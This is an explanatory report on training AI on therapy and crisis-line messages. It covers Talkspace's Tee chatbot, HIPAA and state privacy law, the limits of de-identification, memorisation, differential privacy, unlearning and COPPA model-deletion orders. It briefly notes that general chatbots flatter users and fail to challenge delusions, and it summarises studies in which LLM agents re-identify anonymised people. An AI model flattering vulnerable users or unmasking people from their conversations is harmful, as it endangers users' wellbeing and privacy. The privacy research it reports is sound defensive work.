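The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association, reported in August 2026 that Talkspace had built Tee on some 450 million pieces of therapy data. This is more than three times the 140 million messages Cohen had described, but he was giving the size of the message archive. The larger figure is for the data that went into Tee, which includes diagnoses, treatment goals and appointment notes, several of which can come from one session. Even if Talkspace used every message and every assessment, about 300 million pieces would have to be other kinds of data.

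Alternatively, Talkspace may have cut the messages into smaller pieces. Eight billion words divided by 450 million is about 18 words, roughly the length of a sentence. The company has not published a breakdown, so readers can't tell from either figure how many messages went into Tee or how many patients wrote them. Through the notes, therapists' professional judgements also went into a product that some therapists fear will replace them.

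Talkspace fine-tuned existing large language models (LLMs) on its own data, so two different descriptions of its model can both be true. The Chamber of Commerce describes it as Talkspace's own language model, while Cohen told TD Cowen that it was "on top of other LLMs".

### How far Tee is from therapy

Tee serves a need close to the one patients brought to Talkspace, but it serves other people. Cohen describes people who talk to chatbots and people who seek therapy as "two very different populations with overlap". Some of Tee's users may later see a Talkspace therapist, while others will never see any therapist. Cohen hopes to let patients use Tee between sessions one day.

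In its defence, Talkspace says millions of people already discuss their mental health with general-purpose chatbots that weren't designed for it. Cohen says these chatbots flatter users and fail to challenge delusions, and he points to lawsuits over teenagers' suicides. A model that had learned from real therapists could plausibly do better, and it would need real therapy data. But Talkspace mainly cites Tee's safety features as evidence that it is better, and has published no trial comparing it with other chatbots.

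Patients who joined before 2025 also had some reason not to expect a chatbot. In an earlier webinar, Cohen had said the company had "no intention of using AI to provide care as an AI bot", according to Behavioral Health Business' *Talkspace Has Big Plans for Its LLMs*. Talkspace can reply that Tee does not provide care, because the company describes it as a guide and not a therapist, but a patient who had heard Cohen's assurance might see little difference between the two.

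The company could also move further from the original purpose by licensing its models to other organisations. Asked about this in August 2025, Cohen replied "any and all of the above, depending on what happens", and said his team had already identified eight or ten major uses. He has since mentioned employers as possible customers for Tee and has begun talks with insurers. No licence to an outside organisation was publicly known by early December 2026. Licensing a model to a clinic to detect suicide risk would stay close to the original purpose, while licensing one to an insurer to predict which members will cost the most would be far from it.

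### How HIPAA permits the training

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, covers health plans, the clearinghouses that process claims, and health care providers who send certain transactions, such as insurance claims, electronically. It also covers contractors who handle patient data for any of these. Most consumer apps are not covered, as Moen (2026) explains in *ai therapy apps and your privacy*, but Talkspace's therapy service is. In its privacy policy, the company acknowledges that American patients' records are "protected health information".

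HIPAA lets a provider use this information without patients' permission for treatment, payment and "health care operations", which include checking the quality of care. The suicide alert fits comfortably within those purposes. A chatbot sold to the public fits much less well, but HIPAA also lets a provider use patients' records to create de-identified data, for itself or for anyone else. Once the data meet the legal standard, the privacy rule no longer applies to them. The provider doesn't have to tell patients, and the new use need not be related to their care. European law would also exempt truly anonymous data, but HIPAA defines in advance how much de-identification is enough.

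There are two ways to meet the standard:

- *Expert determination.* A person with suitable statistical knowledge concludes that the risk of a recipient identifying anyone is very small, and documents the reasons.
- *Safe harbor.* The provider removes 18 types of identifier, including names, most places smaller than a state, dates more exact than a year, contact details and voiceprints. The list covers identifiers of relatives, employers and household members too. The provider must also not actually know of a way to identify someone from what remains.

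If a patient wrote, "Dad hasn't spoken to me since I left the Dayton plant on 3 March," the safe harbor would require Talkspace to remove "Dayton" and "3 March" but let it keep the mention of the quarrel. An expert might allow more detail to remain or require that more be removed. When Talkspace announced its models, it described the data behind them as de-identified but did not say which method it had used. The Chamber of Commerce noted that some legal observers doubt whether tools like Tee fully meet the standard. Even if the message met the legal standard, the father might still recognise it.

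HIPAA probably protects people who subscribe only to Tee less than it protects therapy patients, and they may have little protection beyond Talkspace's own promise. The company advertises "HIPAA-grade" privacy, which describes a level of protection, not a legal status. Talkspace's *Tee Privacy Policy* (2026) describes Tee as a wellbeing guide that doesn't provide diagnosis or treatment, and applies the company's HIPAA notice to the care of people who become Talkspace members.

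### Why a transcript may not be a "psychotherapy note"

HIPAA gives psychotherapy notes extra protection. A provider generally needs a patient's written authorisation to use or disclose them, with a few exceptions, such as the therapist's own use in treatment. If Talkspace's transcripts counted as psychotherapy notes, the company would arguably need authorisation even to de-identify them, because de-identification is itself a use.

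Message transcripts are unlikely to qualify as psychotherapy notes. The definition covers notes in which a mental health professional documents or analyses a counselling conversation, and which the provider keeps separate from the rest of the patient's record. A transcript is the conversation itself, half of it written by the patient and all of it stored automatically by the platform. If Talkspace keeps transcripts with the rest of the medical record, they also fail the separation requirement. The definition expressly excludes diagnoses, treatment plans and summaries of progress, which are among the records that went into Tee.

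A patient could argue that the rule exists to protect what people say in therapy, so a word-for-word record should have a stronger claim to protection than a therapist's notes. That is a good reason to change the definition, but a court would have to read the present wording very loosely to reach the same result.

Proof News reported on a nurse practitioner who used Talkspace, a benefit from her former employer, after losing her job while pregnant. She later sued the employer for discrimination, and her therapist agreed to testify for her. The employer's lawyers then got a court order for her records, including her messages to the therapist. One of her own lawyers pointed out that an ordinary therapy session would have left no such record. The case did not involve AI training, but the lawyers' use of her messages, like AI training, was possible only because Talkspace had kept full transcripts.

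Talkspace's privacy policy once said that uses of psychotherapy notes would require written authorisation. Mozilla's *Talkspace* (2022) recorded that the company removed the term "psychotherapy notes" in June 2022 and referred to "chat data" instead. The change could not remove any HIPAA protection, and it may have made the policy more accurate. It also removed a phrase that could have led patients to think the law specially protected their messages.

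### State laws that go further

Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most businesses since March 2024, covers health information that HIPAA does not. A company needs consent to collect or use such data beyond what is necessary for the service a person asked for, and needs a separate signed authorisation to sell them. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. People can have their data deleted and can sue over violations. Nevada has a similar law, but only the state can enforce it.

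Washington's act would probably apply to Tee subscribers in the state, because their chats reveal mental health conditions to a service outside HIPAA. It does little for the therapy patients whose records trained Tee, because it exempts information that HIPAA protects and patient data de-identified to HIPAA's standard. Subscribers may therefore have stronger state rights than the patients, even though their federal protection is weaker.

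California treats mental health apps as health care providers under its medical confidentiality law, so they cannot use identifiable medical information for purposes unnecessary to a patient's care unless the patient authorises it. The state also requires contracts to sell or license de-identified patient data to forbid re-identification, and a business that sells or discloses such data must state which of HIPAA's two de-identification methods it used. These rules would matter if Talkspace licensed its archive, but they might not apply if it licensed only a trained model.

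Utah has the strictest law for chatbots. Since May 2025, it has barred suppliers of mental health chatbots from selling or sharing what users type, with narrow exceptions, even if the text identifies no one. A company may still train its own next product on the messages. It could also argue that a "wellbeing guide" isn't a mental health chatbot, though Tee's advertising would make that hard to argue.

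### What Talkspace told patients and senators

In June 2022, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Cory Booker and Ron Wyden asked Talkspace what data it shared with third parties, including Google and Facebook, and how it informed users (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2022). Talkspace's chief legal officer replied that "all data related to their treatment is strictly used for therapeutic purposes", in a letter quoted by Proof News.

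By April 2023, when Mozilla reviewed Talkspace again, the company's policy allowed it to use therapy data "to build, modify, and develop new products, features, and services". Talkspace's *Privacy Policy* (2025) keeps this wording and applies it to chat transcripts, audio and video.

The two statements are hard to reconcile. Talkspace insists that Tee is not therapy, so training it is not obviously a therapeutic purpose. The company could answer that the senators were asking about advertising, or that de-identified records no longer count as data about anyone's treatment. Both are reasonable readings of a lawyer's letter, but a patient who saw the sentence in 2022 would have taken it to rule out training a commercial chatbot.

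According to the Chamber of Commerce, Talkspace also says that users consented to share the data behind Tee. The company has not published the wording of that consent. Some patients may have made a real choice, since the privacy policy mentions users' "chat sharing preferences", but it doesn't explain what these control. If the company means only that patients accepted the policy, their consent rests on the words "new products", and the Korean regulator rejected almost the same phrase in the Scatter Lab case. American patients can ask for deletion, but the policy lists no way for them to stay in therapy while keeping their messages out of product development. It advises anyone uncomfortable with how the company uses information not to use the service.

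The same policy promises to ask for written authorisation before disclosing identifiable patient records in a university study. A patient therefore gets a separate form for research that might be published for everyone's benefit, but not for a subscription product. The November 2026 policy says Talkspace will ask Tee's subscribers for explicit permission before sending their personal information to outside AI companies, which may not train on it. Talkspace's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the version published for Tee that May, allowed Talkspace itself to use their transcripts to develop new products.

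### New York City's contract

A customer large enough to negotiate can get better terms. In November 2023 New York City signed a $26 million contract with Talkspace for Teenspace, a programme of free therapy for residents aged 13 to 17. In *NYC Contract with Talkspace, Inc. relating to “Teenspace” Tele-health Program* (2024), the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy and its allies warned that the company's policy allowed it to use sign-up answers for marketing.

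The city's reply, NYC Department of Health and Mental Hygiene's *DOHMH Teenspace Program* (2024), said that the contract overrode that policy. Talkspace could use personal data only to provide its mental health services to teenagers, and would have to destroy the data within 30 days if the city asked. In a second letter that December, the department said it would amend the contract to ban commercial use explicitly and to prohibit Talkspace from asking teenagers or parents to consent to it. This is a sensible rule for a service that people turn to in distress, because it prevents a company from getting around the ban by having users click a consent button.

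The contract may still have a gap, because both letters refer to personal data or to teenagers' and parents' data, and neither mentions de-identified data. In its *Teenspace Privacy Policy* (2025), Talkspace promises to use medical information only to provide or improve services to the teenager, but it defines medical information as information that identifies the person. Talkspace could argue that de-identified messages fall outside both promises. The city would have the stronger argument, since the company must first use the personal data to make the de-identified copy, and training a chatbot is not part of the service. Cohen has said that under-18s cannot use Tee because they are more susceptible to an AI agent, but he did not say whether Talkspace used their messages to train it.

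Somebody also has to check that a ban is followed. The city wrote that Talkspace had removed all social media and advertising trackers from the Teenspace site by 11 December 2024. In January the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy and its allies reported 15 advertising trackers and 34 third-party cookies on a Talkspace page offering therapy to teenagers, and asked for an independent audit. Talkspace responded that teenagers can learn about the service through social media. When Gizmodo asked whether the trackers had breached the contract, the city's spokesperson did not answer directly. Anyone could find those trackers with a free scanning tool, but nobody outside the company can see what went into a training set.

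The programme was due to run through November 2026, according to the City of New York. The city has not announced whether it has asked Talkspace to destroy any records.

### The archive's new owner

Universal Health Services (UHS), one of America's largest hospital companies, bought Talkspace for $835 million and announced on 17 August that the deal had closed (Universal Health Services, 2026). Talkspace is now a wholly owned subsidiary, and Cohen reports to the UHS chief executive, but he told Fierce Healthcare that Talkspace would keep its brand, structure and broader direction (*Universal Health Services closes $835M Talkspace acquisition*).

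Control over the messages could change without the messages moving. Talkspace's policy allows it to disclose personal data to an acquirer, and HIPAA lets health care providers transfer records in a merger without asking patients. UHS's announcement discusses Tee but not the archive. The purchase does not cancel existing duties. HIPAA still applies, and a contract like New York's still binds the subsidiary that signed it. Patients are better off than if a bankrupt company had sold their messages to a buyer outside health care.

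UHS runs more than 380 inpatient psychiatric and addiction facilities, and the Chamber of Commerce expects it to offer Tee to its patients. For someone who leaves hospital with no appointment for three weeks, that could be a use fairly close to the purpose for which earlier patients wrote their messages. Cohen plans a "seamless platform" for moving patients between the two companies' services, which would probably bring therapy messages and hospital records closer together. UHS has announced no plan to train a model on the combined records, but HIPAA would not require it to announce one if it de-identified the records first.

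## What removing names protects, and what a trained model keeps

Scatter Lab, Crisis Text Line and Talkspace all said they had removed identifying details from the conversations they reused. Removing names makes it harder for a stranger to recognise someone, but it works less well on conversations than on tables of data.

### Why a story identifies the person who tells it

A hospital's patient table has fixed columns, so before sharing it, the hospital can delete the names, shorten dates of birth to the year and count how many people share each combination of the remaining details. In a conversation, an identifying detail can appear in any sentence, and it is often the reason the person got in touch.

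Suppose a woman texts a crisis line in a city of 1,000,000 people. She mentions that she is a nurse, that she has twins and that she moved from abroad last year. Assume for illustration that 1 in 100 residents is a nurse, 1 in 200 has twins and 1 in 50 arrived from abroad last year, and that these traits are independent of one another. The city then has 10,000 nurses, of whom 50 have twins, of whom one arrived last year:

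1,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/200 × 1/50 = 1

She may have a match even when the expected count is one. Given that she exists, the expected number of other residents like her is about one, and the chance that there are none is roughly 37%. One more independent trait, shared by 1 in 20 people, would raise that chance to about 95%. Real traits are also correlated. If the city's hospitals recruit heavily abroad, the city will have more newly arrived nurses than the calculation implies, and she will be harder to single out.

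HIPAA's safe harbor method would remove the city's name but leave all three traits. Each further message can shrink the group of people who fit the description. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* (Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) applies k-anonymity, a standard measure of that group's size, to clinical conversations.

The people most likely to recognise her already know her. *Barriers to sharing qualitative interview data and suggestions to overcome them*, a research review, warns that insiders may recognise someone from "a manner of speaking or a specific phrase" that a researcher saw no reason to remove.

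An operator can disguise the story itself, but this may ruin it for training. *Anonpsy* (2026), which proposes a way to rewrite psychiatric case histories, describes a trade-off between making a history hard to recognise and preserving the details that support the diagnosis. Disguising a voice can cause a similar loss, since its pauses and delivery may be useful clinical evidence, as Singh, Agarwal and colleagues note in *AegisVox* (2026).

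### What a language model can work out

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about people's use of AI at work, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and asked a language model with web search to find the publications. It found them for six interviews. Some were single-author dissertations, which identified the speaker outright. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes, whereas tracing someone from a long conversation used to take a skilled investigator hours.

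*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, whose identities were known because they had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers had a model summarise each user's posts, removed names and links from the summary, and gave it to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no name for the rest. Each profile cost $1 to $4 to process. The researchers acknowledge that these users were easier to find than most, since people who link to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide.

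*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether removing names prevents identification. The researchers selected 822 people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. A language model used real facts from those pages to write an invented interview with each person, and the researchers removed the names. They then asked 15 configurations of AI models to identify the interviewees. The best five identified the interviewee in 47% to 48% of the transcripts.

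Wen and Li next tried several defences on 143 transcripts in which at least one model had already identified the person. After they ran the transcripts through Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that masks names, places and similar terms, at least one model could still identify the person in 85.3% of them. Presidio had little left to remove, because the researchers had already taken out people's names and the remaining clues were in ordinary phrases about a job or project. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the models' average success rate from 75% to 34%. But doing this to a crisis transcript may change the facts that made it worth training on.

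These rates don't apply directly to people who text a helpline. Wen and Li chose people with a public profile. When they searched for matches to all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they found 43 (3.4%). A teenager who has never published anything may be even harder for a stranger to find. The experiments also did not test whether a parent or ex-partner, who would know what to look for, could recognize the person texting.

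A model can also infer things about people without naming them. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated traits such as their age, gender or religion, then had a model guess each user's country, gender and age bracket. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. It relied partly on stereotypes and misclassified half the women as men. A company that profiled its users this way could therefore expose some users' traits and get others' wrong.

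### How much the cleaning tools miss

Most tests of automatic cleaning use medical notes, which are tidier than conversations. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on 100 notes from a children's cancer service, in which human annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Two purpose-built systems found 76% and 80% of them. The language model with the best overall score found 96%, which still left 211 identifiers, about two per note. The annotators had missed some too. The models removed 414 items that nobody had marked, and when an expert checked 49 of these, all were real identifiers, such as local abbreviations for the hospital. A tool's published score can therefore leave out identifiers that both the tool and the annotators missed.

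Tools can find more identifiers if the operator lets them remove more harmless text. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, combined several detectors that found 98.9% of the identifiers in a set of nursing notes, but nearly half of the passages they flagged were not identifiers. Burkin also cites a model trained on other hospitals' records that found only 39% of the names in these notes, while older tools based on word lists found 97%. Operators therefore have to test a tool on their own records.

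Identifiers are harder to remove from spoken conversation. *DialogPII* (Roller, Czehmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained on invented dialogues, including therapy sessions and emergency calls. On a measure that penalizes both missed identifiers and false alarms, it scored about 91 out of 100 on similar dialogues and 85 on ten real phone calls between friends and relatives. The sample of real calls is small, and their topics differed from those of the training dialogues, but a developer moving from test data to real callers would face the same change.

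A tool with a high success rate can also make many mistakes in a large archive. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* tested a tool on reports about children who might be at risk. The tool found 92% of the 7,464 names, so it missed roughly 600. It found only about 61% of the references to nurseries and hospitals, although there were fewer than 70 of these.

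Researchers who reuse therapy sessions often depend on such tools. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026) used Presidio to clean transcripts of real sessions. *Preprocessing Large-Scale Conversational Datasets* analysed 22,337 sessions that the software company Eleos Health had cleaned with its own models. The researchers never saw the originals. This protected patients by limiting who read the originals, but it also meant the researchers could not check what Eleos's models had missed.

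These scores don't measure the chance that somebody will recognise a patient, as *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* notes about its own results. That chance also depends on how distinctive the remaining text is. A tool could remove every name from the nurse's messages but leave in the mention of twins, which could help somebody recognise the patient.

### How a model memorises its examples

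Training adjusts a model to better predict the next piece of text in its examples. The model can predict a common phrase such as "I can't sleep" from general patterns. A phone number or an unusual family story follows no general pattern, so the model can predict it better only by storing something specific to that text. Repetition strengthens this effect because each repeat adjusts the model towards the same words. A small, sensitive dataset is risky because it may contain many details that appear nowhere else, and developers often train on it several times.

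Researchers test for memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a training example and checking whether it continues with the original words. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a related method to recover hundreds of training passages, including one person's contact details, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. However, GPT-2 had been trained on public web pages rather than private conversations.

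*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a Yale study, gives a better idea of the risk with private records. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 10,000 hospital records to help it diagnose disease, and deliberately left the identifiers in. When they prompted the model with parts of the records, it reproduced 3,192 protected items, including 901 names and 2,212 dates or ages. Some ages may have matched by chance, but this is much less likely for full names.

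The model reproduced text from a record more often when the prompt contained more of that record. Given 50 tokens (words or parts of words), it reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the text that followed in 2.3% of cases. With a 500-token prompt, this rose to 28%. Before the model was trained on the records, the rate with the longer prompt was 7%, so part of the overlap was standard medical phrasing. Extraction would be harder for an outsider with no access to a record than it was for the researchers, but an insider who had part of the record might recover more.

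Removing identifiers before training would have prevented many of these leaks, but not all. The researchers read 200 outputs that overlapped with the original records and found 30 identifiers that their detection tool had missed, along with 98 sensitive details outside the usual definition of an identifier, such as a history of drug use or a death in the family. Stopping training earlier can help a little. In a second model, memorisation of 30-token passages rose from 7.5% after seven passes through the data to 11.6% after ten, while diagnoses became less accurate. But much of the memorisation happened earlier, when extra passes were still improving the diagnoses.

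The danger also depends on what the product does. Software that only labels a customer's mood has no obvious way to reproduce a crisis message, though a test might still reveal whether a particular message was in its training data. A chatbot such as Talkspace's Tee produces free text, so it could more easily repeat training text it memorised.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. Let D be a training set, and D′ the same set with one record added or removed. M is the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and S is any set of possible results, such as all models that would reveal a certain woman's name. The procedure is differentially private if, for every choice of D, D′ and S:

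Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's record can change the chance of any result, and a smaller value is stricter. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for outcomes that break that limit. If ε is 0, adding the woman's record changes almost nothing. If ε is 1, adding it can multiply the chance of any result by at most about 2.7, so a 1% chance that a model trained without her record reveals her name could rise to about 2.7%. If ε is 8, the multiplier is nearly 3,000, so the formula alone would no longer keep that chance below 100%. Models often leak less in tests than the formula allows, but the evidence for that extra protection comes from the tests rather than the guarantee.

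Developers usually achieve this during training by limiting how far each example can move the model's settings and adding random noise to every update. Both steps make it harder for the model to learn rare patterns, which may be the ones a crisis service cares about most.

The loss of quality from private training varies a great deal. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that private training lowered the accuracy of Gemma, a Google model, by 70%, 10% and 30% on different benchmarks. Private training also needed more computing power, because the software has to limit each example's influence separately. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) found that private training reduced leaks and that the loss of quality depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. Better methods can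 recover some of the loss. In *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues let software adjust the limits and the noise during training, which improved results on later tasks by an average of 5.6%.

A company's choice of "record" matters as much as its choice of ε. If each record is one message, the guarantee is weaker for people who wrote many. In the worst case, their ε is the per-message ε multiplied by the number of messages. An average Crisis Text Line conversation has 30 messages, so an ε of 1 per message could become 30, which allows a multiplier of more than ten trillion.

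To protect a person's whole history, a developer must treat everything that person wrote as one record and limit its influence on the model. This usually takes data from many people, because the noise needed to hide a whole history can also hide the patterns the model should learn. The developer must also know which messages came from the same person, and that may be impossible once an operator has unlinked transcripts from phone numbers.

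Even this stronger guarantee covers only the data the person contributed. If the nurse's sister also texted the helpline about her, the sister's messages count as a separate history, and a model could learn about the nurse from them.

### Conversations that nobody had

A developer can also train on synthetic conversations written by a language model, as Naver did for CareCall. A model given only a general description of a crisis call has no access to any real caller's transcript, but one fine-tuned on real transcripts to make the calls sound authentic can memorise passages and repeat them. Training that model with differential privacy would extend the guarantee to everything it wrote, but would probably make the calls less convincing.

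Rewording a conversation doesn't protect people if the facts in it are real. The people in Wen and Li's experiment had not spoken any of the words in the interviews, but the best models still identified nearly half of these people. The researchers decided not to publish the transcripts. A company that uses a model to paraphrase therapy sessions and calls the result synthetic data could expose clients in the same way.

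Fully invented conversations avoid that risk but may be a poor substitute for real ones. When Roller and colleagues generated dialogues with a Google model, the model kept repeating the same names, places and conversational patterns. People had to edit the dialogues by hand, and reviewers still rated the variety of names and other details in the translated versions only 3.5 out of 5. A detector trained on such dialogues might miss someone who describes suicidal feelings in an unusual way.

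### Why deleting a log leaves the model unchanged

A trained model does not normally use its training files when it runs, so deleting them does not change the model. If Loris deleted the helpline's transcripts as requested, that alone would not have changed any software it had already trained on them. Scatter Lab's reply bank was an exception, because Iruda could not have used a message once the company deleted it from the bank.

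Training the model on something else does not reliably remove the old material either. Li and colleagues at Yale examined a medical model that had memorised passages from clinical guidelines. It could still reproduce most of those passages after further training on exam questions.

The dependable method is to retrain the model without the unwanted data. For a large model trained from scratch, this can cost as much as the original training. It is much cheaper for a model like Tee's, because the developer can go back to the general-purpose model it started from and repeat only the fine-tuning. To do this, the developer needs a copy of that starting model and a record of which messages it used. It must also deal with anything it made from the old version, such as synthetic conversations or a smaller model trained on its answers. If requests arrive every week, the developer could collect them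 and retrain every few months, though the people making them would have to wait.

In approximate unlearning, the developer adjusts the finished model instead of retraining it, for instance by reversing the usual training so that it becomes less likely to produce the unwanted text. According to *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025), this takes fewer resources than retraining and may barely affect the model's general performance. The paper also cites evidence that unlearning can weaken other people's privacy.

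Several studies have found that supposedly forgotten content can return. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) recovered some of it without changing the model, by putting extra emphasis on certain key words in the question. Unlearning had mainly taught the model to pay less attention to those words. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) summarises other work that recovered content by rephrasing or translating a question, and studies how later training can bring the content back. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) offers the explanation that further training may change how a model retrieves knowledge without erasing it.

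Much of this research concerns facts connected to many other facts, such as information about a well-known person. A private message that appeared once in training might be easier to remove. But a company that relied on approximate unlearning would have to show that no rephrased question could recover the message. If it retrained the model instead, it could point to a training set that never contained the message. A regulator can avoid the problem by ordering the company to destroy the whole model.

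### Exposure and unwanted use

People can object to reuse because it might expose them or because it serves a purpose they did not accept, and either problem can occur without the other. When Li told Anthropic that some of its interviewees were identifiable, the company replied that they had consented to the release of their raw transcripts. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The interviewees had accepted publication, but some may still have expected to remain anonymous, especially because the interview script for one group said that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

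In the dispute over Loris, EPIC objected to the commercial use of the messages, even if nobody could trace a message to its sender. Better de-identification would have made exposure less likely, but it would not have changed the software's purpose.

Differential privacy has the same limit. It hides what is particular to one person but preserves the patterns many people share, which are what a company needs to recognise frustration in customers' messages. A defender of the Loris arrangement could say that leaving out any one texter would have produced almost the same software, so no individual lost anything. This is a strong answer to someone who fears exposure. But the same could be said to every texter, and without their conversations there would have been nothing to license. Even if one person's conversations barely change the software, that does not entitle anyone else to decide how they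 are used.

The difference also affects what people want from deletion. Someone who fears exposure may be satisfied if tests show that the model cannot reveal her messages. A therapy client who objects to chatbots replacing therapists would want her messages out of the model even if nobody could trace them to her. Retraining without them would achieve that for future versions, but it could not undo the sales the company had already made with her help, so she would need the chance to refuse before training began.

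## Children's data and orders to destroy models

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress passed in 1998, generally requires companies to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) writes and enforces the detailed rule under the act. In a few cases, it has made companies destroy models built with people's data, a remedy known as model deletion or algorithmic disgorgement.

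### Whom COPPA protects

The COPPA rule covers commercial websites and online services directed to children, and any other commercial service whose operator has "actual knowledge" that it collects personal information from a child under 13. A talking toy with an online service is clearly covered. A general-purpose chatbot is covered only if the company knows that a user is a child, so a company that never asks about age may have fewer duties than one that does. Most nonprofits fall outside COPPA, so Crisis Text Line probably has no duties under it towards a 12-year-old who texts. COPPA does not protect 13-year-olds on any service.

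The US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022), filed against the weight-loss app Kurbo, lists three things a company must do before it collects, uses or discloses a child's information: write a clear and complete notice, make reasonable efforts to get it directly to a parent, and obtain "verifiable parental consent". Consent is verifiable if the method is reasonably likely to ensure that the person agreeing is the parent. A signed form or a credit card payment can be enough. If the company will not disclose the information to anyone, it can use an email with a further step, such as a confirmation message. A tick box alone is not enough because the child can tick it.

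Verification confirms who agreed, but not that the parent understood what would happen to the recordings. A parent could pass every check without knowing that "improving our services" might include making a product for somebody else.

Under COPPA, personal information includes any recording of a child's voice. It also includes anything a child tells the service, if the company combines it with an identifier such as a device number. A transcript with every identifier removed may therefore fall outside COPPA, much as de-identified patient records fall outside HIPAA.

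### The 2025 amendments

The FTC approved changes to the rule in January 2025, but the incoming administration froze unpublished regulations. The agency approved the changes again under its new chair, with minor revisions (Keller and Heckman, 2025), and published the amended *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) on 22 April 2025. The amendments took effect on 23 June, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). They are now fully in force.

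Under the new text, a parent must be able to agree to the collection and use of a child's information without agreeing to its disclosure to third parties. The exception is a disclosure that is "integral" to the service, such as sending a question to the company that generates a toy's answers. Venable (2025) notes that the rule does not specify how or when companies should ask for the separate consent.

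That provision does not mention AI, but the FTC addressed training in the commentary it published with the rule. The agency wrote that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral and need consent, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025). The commentary shows how the FTC will apply the rule, though a court could read "integral" differently.

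The position covers only disclosure to third parties. If a toy maker gives children's recordings to a software firm that wants to train a sales assistant, it needs separate parental consent. If the toy maker trains the assistant itself and sells the finished product, it may not have disclosed any child's information. It would still need general parental consent to that use, but it could request this together with consent to its other uses. The amendment therefore applies more to arrangements like the Loris licence than to in-house training like Talkspace's.

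The limits on keeping data apply in both situations. According to *Data retention and deletion requirements* on eCFR, the government's online text of the rule, a company may keep a child's information only as long as "reasonably necessary to fulfill the specific purpose(s)" of collection, and not indefinitely. The full provision, reproduced by EdLaw, also requires the company to publish in its online notice a written policy that states the purposes, the business need for retention and a timeframe for deletion.

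This protection is weaker than European purpose limitation because it requires a company to name its purposes and set a time limit, but does not test whether one purpose is close to another. A company could name "developing speech products" at the start, set a period of three years and defend both to the FTC. Deleting the recordings on time would also leave any model already trained on them unchanged.

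COPPA's amended definition of personal information lists voiceprints, as Morrison Foerster's *COPPA Rule Updates Are Here (for Now)* points out. A voiceprint is a numerical pattern that can identify a speaker. A company that deletes a child's recordings but keeps the voiceprint still holds the child's personal information.

### Everalbum and the origin of the remedy

The FTC first ordered a company to delete algorithms in 2019, in its case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. Cambridge Analytica had already collapsed, but in 2021 the FTC applied the same remedy to Everalbum, which was still selling its technology.

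Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos. In 2017 it added face recognition to group pictures by the people in them. According to *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* (Singer and Goodyear, 2021), the company then used faces from customers' photos to develop face recognition that its business brand, Paravision, offered to other companies for security and payments. The case was not about children or conversations, but few American enforcement cases are closer examples of reusing customers' data for an unrelated product.

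The FTC alleged deception, because Everalbum had said it would not apply face recognition unless users turned it on, and had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The agency did not object to the difference between the two products as such. The settlement required the company to destroy models developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric information. It included no fine, because the law did not allow one for a first offence of this kind.

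In *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2021), Chopra called the order "an important course correction". The FTC's 2019 settlement with Google and YouTube, which he had voted against, let the companies keep algorithms improved with illegally obtained children's data.

### Kurbo: a diet app for eight-year-olds

Kurbo launched in 2014 as a weight-management service for children aged eight and over, teenagers and families. A child entered height, weight, exercise and meals, and the app sorted foods into red, yellow and green. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, bought Kurbo in 2018. By February 2020 more than 279,500 people had used the service, and at least 18,600 of them were listed as under 13.

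The sign-up screen offered two choices, one for parents and one for people who were "at least 13". The government argued that this showed children how to sign up without a parent. Hundreds of users who had claimed to be 13 or older later changed their birth dates to show they were younger, and they could keep using the app until FTC staff contacted the companies.

The app gave parents no notice about data collection until November 2019, and the first notice was in a series of links that nobody had to open. Until August 2021, the companies took no steps to check that the person agreeing in the app was a parent, and they kept children's information indefinitely unless a parent asked them to delete it, even if an account had been dormant for years. They then switched to a three-year limit, which the government still considered too long.

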